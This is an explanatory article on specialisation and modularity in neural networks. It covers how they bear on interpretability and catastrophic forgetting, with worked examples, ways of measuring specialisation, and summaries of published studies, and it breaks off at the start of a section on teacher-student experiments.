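# Modularity and neuron specialisation in neural networks: their use for interpretability and continual learning

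## What specialisation, modularity and catastrophic forgetting are

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training tunes those settings on example data until the outputs are useful, but ordinarily does not set in advance which part of the network handles which part of the job. A network has *specialised* when particular parts of it matter for particular tasks or kinds of input. It is *modular* when its parts form groups that one can treat as separate components.

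Researchers have pursued specialisation and modularity for two reasons. A network whose parts have separate functions might be easier for people to inspect, which is the aim of interpretability. It might also be better at *continual learning*, because new training would disturb fewer of the parts that older abilities depend on. Continual learning means learning from tasks or data that arrive one after another, without full access to earlier data. Without some safeguard, later training can cause a sharp loss of earlier abilities, usually called *catastrophic forgetting*.

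### A small network

A simple neural network might score pictures for whether they show an animal. Its first input equals 1 if the picture contains stripes, and its second equals 1 if the picture contains wheels. Both inputs feed two *neurons*, A and B, which together make up a *layer*. Each neuron multiplies every input by a number, called a *weight*, and adds up the products. Its output, or *activation*, is that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Neuron A has weights of 0.5 for stripes and 0.5 for wheels, while neuron B has weights of 1 for stripes and −1 for wheels. The animal score is A's activation times a further weight of 1, plus B's activation times a further weight of 0.5.

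A zebra (stripes, no wheels) produces an activation of 0.5 in A and 1 in B, so its score is 1, which is correct. A car (wheels, no stripes) produces 0.5 in A and 0 in B, so its score is 0.5 when it should be 0.

Training corrects such errors by *gradient steps*. A formula called the loss measures the error, here as half the squared difference between the score and the right answer. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the car, the gradient of the weight leaving A is the error times A's activation, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the weight leaving B it is 0.5 × 0 = 0. With a step size of 1, and the first layer held fixed for simplicity, the weight leaving A falls from 1 to 0.75 and the weight leaving B does not change. The car's score improves to 0.375, but the zebra's score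 falls from 1 to 0.875, even though the step used only the car.

When training on one task harms performance on another, this is called *interference*. Here, the interference came entirely through neuron A, which was active for both pictures.

Real networks stack many layers and can have billions of weights, but they are built from the same parts. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the counterpart of a single neuron is a feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces.

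### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Stripes and wheels are features in the example. In a large network, a feature might be a curved edge or a sentence being in French. Neuron B is *monosemantic* because it responds to only one feature. Neuron A is *polysemantic* because it responds to two unrelated features, so someone who looked only at zebras would mistake it for a stripe detector. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on interpreting the insides of neural networks, lists polysemantic neurons as a hazard because interpretations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

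One explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. For example, the activations of two neurons define a plane, with one axis per neuron, and three features can share that plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the other two is −0.5, which can be removed by setting negative readings to zero. When two features are present at strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is only 0.5. Superposition therefore lets a network use fewer neurons, but it causes errors when features occur together and makes most neurons' activations depend on several features.

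*Selectivity* is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class or task than to others. It is a correlation, so even a highly selective neuron may not matter to the output. Researchers test for causation with *ablation*, in which they set a part of the network to zero, or to its average value, and observe what the network then fails at. If removing part A harms only task A and removing part B harms only task B, the result is a *double dissociation*, a standard that comes from the study of brain damage.

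Ablation can also reveal specialisation that no single neuron shows. It can target a *subspace*, a set of directions in a layer's activations that need not line up with individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of them by ablation. In networks built with the smooth tanh function, ablating chosen neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, while ablating subspaces found by rotating the axes gave 0.37. Networks built with the softplus function reached 0.59 when neurons were ablated. Functions that are mixed within individual neurons may therefore still be separable along other directions.

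### Structural modularity and functional specialisation

The word "modular" is used for two claims that are often made together. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system as one whose elements connect strongly within subsystems and weakly across them. This is *structural modularity*, which can be identified from the wiring. Salatiello adds that modules are typically specialised and largely autonomous. *Functional specialisation* means that a part matters for one task or kind of input and little for others. The wiring alone does not establish this, because it is a claim about behaviour.

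Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how far structural modularity leads to specialisation. They built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons each and showed each subnetwork its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each subnetwork could therefore recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit, odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the subnetworks from one to all 10,000 in each direction, and measured specialisation in three ways.

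Specialisation rose as the connections thinned out, but very late. On two of the three measures, it began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. On the third, it stayed low until roughly 11% remained. At about 18%, there was little or no specialisation, although a standard index of structural modularity was already 0.35 out of a possible 0.5. This result is more telling because Béna and Goodman designed their toy task to allow a division of labour.

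A *module* is a group of neurons or weights that researchers treat as a single part, whatever their reason for grouping them. A *circuit* is the set of neurons and connections that together carry out one behaviour, and it may span several modules or occupy only part of one.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In the zebra example, one gradient step did only mild damage, and early researchers expected the damage to stay mild over more steps. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that the effects of these changes do not largely cancel out.

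McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment used simple sums, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) gives the figures. They first trained a network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2). Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by round 15 the network answered none of them correctly.

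People also forget old material when they learn new material, but more gradually. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it again forgot the first pairs abruptly.

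The network was large enough to hold both sets of facts. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that a network that forgets when it learns two tasks in sequence can typically learn both if the training data mix them. The toy network, for example, would score both the zebra and the car correctly if the weight leaving A were 0 and the weight leaving B were 1. Training on cars alone never produces those weights, because it drives the weight leaving A towards 0 but leaves the weight leaving B at 0.5, so the zebra's score falls to 0.5.

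French traces catastrophic forgetting to the single set of weights in which a network stores all its knowledge. Sharing weights also lets the network generalise from one example to another, so reducing the sharing can weaken generalisation. Many early remedies reduced the overlap between the neurons that different inputs activate. In some of these studies, networks forgot less but also generalised less well to new examples. A system that resists change keeps what it has learned but may therefore learn new things badly, a broader tension that researchers call the *stability–plasticity dilemma*.

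A network that gives wrong answers on an old task after training on a new one has not always lost the knowledge. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn its first task and found that a little retraining often restored its performance. According to French, later studies found forgetting that was harder to reverse.

### Three families of remedy

*A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) sorts continual-learning methods into three families by how they store and use information about earlier tasks.

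*Replay* methods keep some of the old data, or train a second model to generate imitations of it, and mix these examples into the training for the new task. *Regularisation* methods add a penalty to the loss instead of keeping old examples. The penalty discourages changes either to weights that appear important for earlier tasks or to the network's outputs, compared with those of its previous version. *Parameter isolation* methods dedicate different weights or neurons to different tasks. The designer can add a new branch for each task and freeze the old ones, or keep the network at a fixed size and give each task a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones (or values between) that switches weights or neurons off or on.

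The families of continual learning methods differ in how far they tie particular weights to particular tasks. Replay leaves every weight open to every task, and a penalty on outputs also leaves open how the network divides work internally. A penalty on important weights ties particular weights to particular tasks to some degree, and isolation does so fully. These last two kinds of method link continual learning to specialisation.

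The three-way division is still in use. *Neural Networks Remember More* (2025) applies it to language models, and *SPARS* (2026) adds a fourth group for hybrid methods. The boundaries between groups vary from one classification to another, though. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues list six approaches, and they classify methods that use stored examples to block harmful gradient steps as optimisation, whereas De Lange and colleagues classify them as replay.

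### Whether the tester supplies the task

Methods that isolate each task in its own mask or branch need a way to choose the right one for each new input. In many of them, the experimenter supplies the *task identity*, meaning which task the input belongs to. How well a method appears to prevent forgetting depends heavily on whether it is given the task identity.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings by what happens at test time. Their main example splits a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

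- In *task-incremental* learning the tester supplies the task identity. The network only has to choose between the two digits of a known pair.
- In *domain-incremental* learning the tester withholds it, but the possible answers are the same for every task, for example "odd" or "even".
- In *class-incremental* learning the tester withholds it and the network must choose among all ten digits, so it has to work out the task as well as the answer.

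The same methods gave very different results in the three settings. The figures below are average accuracies over all five tasks at the end of training. Elastic weight consolidation is a regularisation method that penalises changes to important weights.

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no safeguard | 84.32% | 60.13% | 19.89% |
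| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.06% | 63.03% | 20.64% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 98.98% | 93.75% | 88.79% |
| A separate small network for each task | 99.57% | not applicable | not applicable |
| All tasks together | 99.67% | 98.59% | 98.17% |

Elastic weight consolidation appears to nearly solve catastrophic forgetting when the network is told which task each input belongs to, but it does hardly better than no safeguard in the class-incremental setting, where the network isn't told. A network that recognises only the last two of the ten digits it learned scores about 20%.

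The row for separate networks matters most for claims about modularity. Separate networks cannot interfere with one another, so by construction they don't forget. In the task-incremental setting, the useful comparison is therefore between a method and a set of small separate networks with the same total number of weights. Most of the methods that van de Ven and colleagues tested did worse than the separate networks. To do better, a method has to use what it learned on one task to improve another, and strict separation rules that out.

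Adding a component that guesses the task does not solve the problem by itself, because telling apart tasks that never appeared together in training is also a class-incremental problem, according to the 2024 chapter. Some modular networks do contain such a component, called a *router*, which chooses which of several parallel subnetworks, or *experts*, process an input.

"Task-based" training means that the data arrive in blocks, one task at a time, whereas "task-incremental" means that task identity is available at test time. Many class-incremental experiments are also task-based.

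### The proposal that joins the two aims

Continual-learning researchers want specialised parts so that a network keeps its old abilities as it learns new ones, and interpretability researchers want them so that people can study one part at a time. Räuker and colleagues proposed that some of the same methods could serve both purposes. They class certain continual-learning methods as "intrinsic" interpretability tools, which train a network to be easier to study rather than analysing it after training.

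Their argument covers weights, neurons and groups of neurons. If a training method updates some weights more for one task than for another, the record of those updates gives a natural way to describe each weight by the tasks it serves. If a method adds new neurons for each new task, a neuron is less likely to detect features of several unrelated tasks. If a network consists of modules, a person can analyse them separately. As an example of the overlap, Räuker and colleagues cite a method that used attention to make neurons specialise and also reduced catastrophic forgetting. On their account, the tasks define the modules, and each weight or neuron becomes a partial member of one or more of them.

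The reasoning is plausible, but it is based on how the methods operate, and nobody had measured whether people understood the resulting networks any better. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on continual learning did not focus on making any part of a network easier to interpret, and they suggest the idea as a direction for future work.

The benefit is likely to be partial. We can know that a neuron belongs to task 3, and therefore when it matters, without knowing what it computes. If task 3 involves ten kinds of animal, a neuron reserved for it can still respond to several unrelated features within that task. A reserved neuron may also do nothing useful, since trained networks commonly contain neurons that can be removed without hurting performance. Räuker and colleagues themselves cite a study of pruned networks, which have had many weights deleted, that found the remaining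 neurons no easier to interpret.

The proposal thus depends on three questions, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is whether parts of the network have specialised, which ablation tests most directly. The second is whether people can understand what those parts do, which requires an explanation that correctly predicts the network's behaviour. The third is whether old abilities are protected. To answer it, experimenters must retest the earlier tasks after later training and state whether the network received the task identity.

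Specialisation, interpretability and resistance to forgetting can occur in any combination. A separate network for every task is as specialised as possible and forgets nothing, but each network may be as hard to understand as any other. Replay can preserve old abilities while every neuron stays mixed. A neuron that specialised during ordinary training can lose its function once later data activate it and gradient steps change its weights, even if people understand that function perfectly.

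## How specialisation is measured and what ordinary training produces

Researchers measure specialisation in several ways. Examining only a network's weights gives the weakest evidence. Recording how activations change with the input gives stronger evidence, and removing a part and testing what the network can no longer do gives the strongest. The same network can look specialised on one measure and mixed on another, so the claim that a network "is modular" means little unless it specifies the measure.

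### Clusters in the wiring

The *normalised cut* measures how cleanly neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Each neuron becomes a point in a graph, and each connection becomes a link whose weight is the size of the connection's weight, ignoring its sign. For a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ:

normalised cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

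Here W(X, rest) is the total weight of the links that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), is the total weight of the links attached to each neuron, summed over all neurons in the group. A low cut means that the groups are clearly separated.

Suppose a network has four neurons, with A1 and B1 in the first layer, A2 and B2 in the second, and links only between layers. The links A1–A2 and B1–B2 have weight 0.9, and the links A1–B2 and B1–A2 have weight 0.1. The links leaving the group of A1 and A2 add up to 0.2. Each neuron's links add up to 1, so the group's volume is 2 and it contributes 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 to the cut. The group of B1 and B2 contributes the same, so the cut is 0.2. If all four links had weight 0.5, each group would contribute 1 / 2 and the cut would be 1.0.

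Dividing the cut by the number of groups makes it easier to interpret. If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its link ends with probability proportional to the link's weight, the result is the chance that the link leads out of the group. In the example, this chance is 10% for the clustered network and 50% for the uniform one.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured the cut of trained image classifiers, using an algorithm that searches for 12 groups with a low cut. Because any uneven set of weights can produce some clustering by chance, they compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. Some networks had been *pruned*, which here meant deleting 90% of the weights, or trained with *dropout*, which silences random neurons.

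| Network and training data | Cut after training | Average cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| The same, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 |

The fully connected networks in the table were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies, and six large ImageNet networks trained by other researchers were each more clustered than at least 99 of their 100. The pruned small convolutional networks were less clustered than their shuffled copies, as were fully connected networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The result also depends on the number of groups. With two groups instead of 12, no pruned digit network was significantly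 clustered.

Even where the clustering is real, it is slight. The most clustered digit network in the table has a cut of 8.35 over 12 groups, so a link end picked as above leads out of its group about 70% of the time, compared with about 86% before training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 work replaced, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

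Clusters seem to form when a network learns, not simply when it takes gradient steps. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks could not learn the labels, and before pruning the cut stayed at its initial value. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and ended up more clustered than their shuffled copies.

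There is less evidence that the clusters correspond to kinds of data. In one test, networks were shown two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, a task for which it helps to process the halves separately. The cut of the pruned networks was 0.72 lower than that of their shuffled copies. The difference was 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the networks only had to name it. But when Filan and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, the cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. They had expected the mixture to give a lower cut than either if separate regions of the network handled the two kinds of picture. They caution that the line pictures were artificial.

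### How activations vary with the input

The *class selectivity index* compares a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average activation for all other classes, μ_other:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

The class selectivity index ranges from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron that averages 0.8 for zebras and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.6. Because the index depends on the class labels, a stripe detector that responds to zebras, tigers and bees can score lower than a neuron that responds to only one class, even though the detector responds to a single feature.

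When a network performs several tasks, *fractional task variance* asks in which of two tasks a neuron's activation varies more. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues introduced it in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019). For neuron i and tasks A and B:

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

Var_A is the variance of the neuron's activation across trials of task A. The score runs from −1, when the neuron varies only during task B, to +1, when it varies only during task A. Because the score is a ratio, a neuron that barely varies can still score +1.

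*Mutual information* applies the same idea to whole modules. Suppose that each input has a class c and that we record which module m is most active, or which expert a router picks. Then:

I(C; M) = Σ p(c, m) × log₂ [ p(c, m) / (p(c) × p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of class and module, and p is how often each occurs. With two equally common classes and two modules, the value is 1 bit if each class always uses its own module and 0 if both classes use both modules equally. If each class uses its own module 90% of the time, the value is about 0.53 bits. A high value means that the class predicts which module is active, but the modules might still compute the same thing.

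### Removing a part

The basic quantity in an ablation test is the drop in accuracy:

Δ = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy after ablation

A large drop on task A alone suggests that the part matters specifically for A, but A may simply be the more fragile task. A double dissociation deals with this by requiring the opposite pattern from a second part. Saha and colleagues put the requirement into one number, the *double-dissociation index*:

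DDI = max( min(Δ₁ target, Δ₂ target) − max(Δ₁ other, Δ₂ other), 0 )

"Target" is the drop on the task that an ablation is meant to harm, and "other" is the drop on the remaining task. The index is the smaller of the two "target" drops minus the larger of the two "other" drops.

For example, they trained ten recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. Ablating the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion to 50.8% and on colour to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace cut accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger side effect (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28 for these averages. The index could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task, because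 there are two possible answers and guessing gives 50%.

Ablation also has weaknesses. If two neurons do the same job, removing only one may change nothing. Setting activations to zero can also put a network into a state that never occurred in training. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, cite neuroscience research that found that damaging one part at a time can mislead researchers about causes, even in studies that report double dissociations.

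### Selective neurons and important neurons

Much early interpretability work looked for neurons that responded mainly to one kind of input and assumed they were the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on small photographs and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They then silenced neurons, or whole feature maps, and found that a neuron's selectivity index was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost. Networks that had memorised wrongly labelled images also relied more on single neurons than networks that did well on new images.

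Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of a neuron's effect on overall accuracy. But removing one neuron could significantly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted that reduction well. These findings are consistent because, in a test with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a neuron that only one class depends on can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy class by class to detect this kind of specialisation.

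Both studies examined networks after training, whereas Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training. They added the average selectivity index, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. The sign of the constant determined whether training raised or lowered selectivity. Lowering it improved the accuracy of an 18-layer network on a reduced version of ImageNet by more than 2%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network and dataset they tried.

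This is strong evidence that image classifiers do not need class-selective neurons at the end of training, and that forcing neurons to be selective harms performance. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) qualified this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, finding that such neurons appear in the first few passes through ImageNet and then largely recede. Suppressing selectivity early harmed training, while suppressing it late had little effect on final accuracy. In a follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos also found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural image corruptions but less robust to deliberately constructed attacks.

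All of these results concern single neurons and image classes, so they do not rule out specialisation in weights or in directions that span multiple neurons.

### Searching for the weights behind a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for specialisation in individual weights, on the grounds that two functions can share a neuron while using different weights to reach it. They train a network as usual, freeze its weights, and then learn a mask for one function:

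1. Each weight i gets an adjustable number lᵢ, and the weight stays in the network with probability σ(lᵢ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability starts at 0.9.
2. At each training step, the method draws a random mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities and runs the masked network on examples of the chosen function.
3. Gradient steps adjust the numbers to reduce the error. A penalty proportional to the sum of all lᵢ pushes weights out of the mask unless the function needs them.
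4. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability exceeds 0.5.

Repeating this for a second function gives a second mask. One measure of overlap divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Another divides the same count by the size of the smaller mask, so it equals 1 when one mask contains the other. Csordás and colleagues relied more on a behavioural test, in which they applied one function's mask, or its inverse, and measured accuracy on both functions.

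In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, and give the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between. In the simpler of two kinds of network, applying the mask for one operation left a network that tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. This suggests some specialisation by function, though Csordás and colleagues warned that the separation might be too weak to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

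In another experiment, the network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, from separate inputs to separate outputs. Ordinary training produced two adders, although one could have done both sums. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, keeping only the weights in the mask for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% (chance) on the second. Keeping only the weights outside the mask gave 2% on the first and 100% on the second. By the standard of a double dissociation this is nearly perfect specialisation, even though both parts perform the same operation. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network computed.

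They also found weights specific to single classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They learned a mask on nine of the ten classes, leaving the output layer intact, and tested the masked network on all ten. Accuracy fell sharply on the excluded class and only slightly on the others. Without the weights for "airplane", the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

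A learned mask can mislead, because the search may find a subnetwork that *can* perform a function instead of the one that normally does. In 2021, Béna and Goodman pointed out that such searches find capable subnetworks even in random, untrained networks, although the masks they found in trained networks performed substantially better. The drop in the class experiment may also overstate how many weights served only the airplane class, because a mask trained without airplanes benefits from removing weights that push other images towards the answer "airplane".

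### When separate wiring leads to separate functions

In a 2021 experiment, Béna and Goodman found that two subnetworks specialised only when very few connections joined them. In their 2025 article, they repeated the experiment with smaller modules and explored when specialisation appears. They used the same odd-or-even digit task, in which each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit.

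Each module now has 25 neurons, enough to solve the task without much to spare. Béna and Goodman control structural modularity through p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. The standard index of structural modularity is then:

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

It runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. To measure function, they first score how closely each module m is tied to each digit, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1. The module's own specialisation F(m) is its score for one digit minus its score for the other, and for the whole network:

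F = |F(module 0) − F(module 1)| / 2

F equals 1 when each module is tied entirely to a different digit. They computed the scores in three ways:

- They trained a new classifier to read a digit from one module's activations.
- They trained a classifier on both modules and then ablated one.
- They measured how similar a module's activations stayed when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

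On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, which corresponds to fewer than about 11% of the possible connections. It rose sharply only near Q's maximum.

Limiting the number of neurons had a similar effect to limiting the number of connections. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise two digits alone. Specialisation did not develop when one digit could be predicted from the other. These results suggest that ordinary networks, which usually have spare capacity, are under little pressure to specialise even when their wiring would allow it.

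Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single input. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange signals, and it kept falling when the images were noisy and further communication brought further information. A measurement taken at one time step can therefore miss a division of labour that existed a few steps earlier. The three measures can also miss specialisation in which one module makes all the decisions and the other supplies context. This often happened in networks where each module had its own output, and it was scored as low specialisation because the deciding module had information about both digits.

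### Modules that no single neuron reveals

Most of the methods above start from neurons, weights, or groups the designer has fixed. A network can keep its functions separate even if no neuron-by-neuron test detects the separation.

Suppose that task A depends on a signal a and task B on a signal b. Neuron 1 has the activation (a + b) / √2, and neuron 2 has (a − b) / √2. If a varies only during task A and b varies equally only during task B, each neuron varies equally in both tasks, so its fractional task variance is 0. Ablating either neuron damages both signals. But the sum of the two activations, divided by √2, is a, and their difference, divided by √2, is b. Removing the first combination destroys a and leaves b untouched, so the network has two completely separate parts, which lie along directions rotated by 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

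Saha and colleagues turned this possibility into three nested levels of modularity:

- *Unit-level* modularity exists if different neurons serve the two functions.
- *Orthogonal* modularity exists if the functions separate after a rotation of the activations, which keeps all lengths and angles.
- *Linear* modularity exists if they separate after an invertible linear map, which may also stretch and skew the axes within a set limit.

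The linear level matters when two signals lie along directions that are not at right angles. Zeroing the direction of one signal then also removes part of the other, but skewed axes can separate them.

For each level, their method learns a map Q that turns the activations h into z = Qh and divides z into three blocks: one for task A, one for task B and a remainder. Q is trained so that a linear readout can produce the correct answers for A from A's block, and likewise for B. To test causation after training, the method applies Q at every time step, sets one block to zero, maps the result back with the inverse of Q and lets the network continue. Saha and colleagues then measured accuracy on 500 new trials of each task.

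Their main comparison used the 11-task recurrent networks mentioned earlier, which have 256 neurons and tasks adapted from Yang and colleagues. They chose two tasks that share no computation. In "Anti", the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1", it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

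Fractional task variance repeated the pattern that Yang and colleagues had reported. In the softplus network, 74% of neurons had a score above 0.5 in size, and they formed two clear groups. In the tanh network only 30% did, and most neurons varied to a similar degree in both tasks. According to Saha and colleagues, Yang and colleagues had concluded from this that tanh networks lack modular structure. The ablations gave these double-dissociation indices:

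| What the ablation removes | Tanh network | Softplus network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by fractional task variance | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A more thorough search for the best neurons raised the tanh figure only to 0.08, so a poor choice of neurons does not explain the gap. The tanh network kept the two tasks substantially apart, but not in separate neurons. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map cannot be worse than the best rotation. The difference must come from an imperfect search or from chance in the test.

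Because a flexible enough map might create a separation that the network does not have, Saha and colleagues compared their learned maps with two controls. In the ten networks that judged motion and colour, the learned maps reached an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps learned from shuffled answers. The separation therefore depends on structure in the network.

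For tasks that share much of their computation, the method also found almost no sign of separate modules at any level in these networks, as it should. One task related to "DM1" adds a delay between the two stimuli, and another requires the network to ignore part of the input. When Saha and colleagues tried to separate "DM1" from either, the index never exceeded 0.052 in any linear setting. The high figures in the table therefore describe one pair of unrelated tasks. A researcher must also name the two functions in advance, and nobody has yet extended the method to more than two at a time.

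Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to larger, pretrained networks. In the image network Swin-Base, they looked for one subspace that carries an image's content and another that carries its artistic style. They then measured how often an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its style. When they could only sort neurons into groups, these matches were 1.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace. The ratio rose to 7 after a rotation and 16 after a linear map. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in the language model GPT-2 XL, but the style results for the ResNet family of image networks were weak with all three methods.

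These tests are weaker than the ablations because they show where information is present, not whether the network uses it. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, the single direction that best tracked the motion signal accounted for 77% of its variance, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

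## Why new learning overwrites old, and when separation prevents it

A network forgets an old task when training on a new one changes its weights in directions that the old task depends on. A short calculation shows how much any small weight change increases the old task's loss, and how two tasks can share every weight without interfering.

### What a change in the weights costs an old task

Suppose that training on task A has reached a minimum of A's loss, and that training on task B then moves the weights by d, a list with one number per weight. For small moves, A's loss becomes approximately:

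new loss ≈ old loss + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

The gradient g holds the slope of A's loss for each weight, and gᵀd multiplies each slope by the matching move and adds up the results. The *curvature* H is a square table of numbers. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the middle term disappears:

forgetting ≈ ½ dᵀHd

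Here dᵀHd is the sum of dᵢ × Hᵢⱼ × dⱼ over all pairs of weights. Forgetting is small when d lies in directions in which A's loss is flat.

Suppose a network has two weights that both move by 0.5, so d = (0.5, 0.5). If H has a 4 for the first weight and 0 elsewhere, forgetting is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5, all of it from the first weight. Task A does not use the second weight, so training on task B can change it without causing forgetting. Specialised weights provide this kind of separation.

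If all four entries of H are instead 2, the sum simplifies to 2 × (d₁ + d₂)², so A's loss depends only on the total of the two weights. The same move now raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, but the move d = (0.5, −0.5) doesn't raise it at all, because the total stays the same. Neither weight is specialised, since moving either one alone by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25. Two tasks can therefore depend on different directions in weight space even when both use every weight, much as Saha and colleagues found tasks that shared neurons but occupied different subspaces.

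Training on a new task can miss a direction of weight change that would improve that task without harming the old one. In the toy network that scored zebras and cars, lowering the weight leaving neuron A by 0.25 and raising the weight leaving neuron B by 0.125 would have improved the car's score and left the zebra's unchanged. Gradient steps on the car never take this direction, because the car does not activate B and the weight leaving B therefore gets no gradient.

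The same reasoning applies to any layer that feeds a linear output, if the earlier layers stay fixed and the loss is the squared error. Gradient steps for task B move the output weights only along the activation patterns that B's inputs produce. Moving the weights at right angles to the patterns that A's inputs produce doesn't change A's loss. So if all of B's patterns are at right angles to all of A's, training on B leaves A's loss unchanged. In practice, the formula is only approximate, because the earlier layers change too and large weight changes can reach a region where H no longer describes the loss.

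### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

Theorists use *teacher–student* experiments to test whether, as we might expect, a network forgets most when the new task is least like the old one. These experiments let them set the similarity of two tasks exactly. The teacher is a network with fixed random weights that supplies the right answers for random inputs, and the student is a second network that learns to reproduce those answers.

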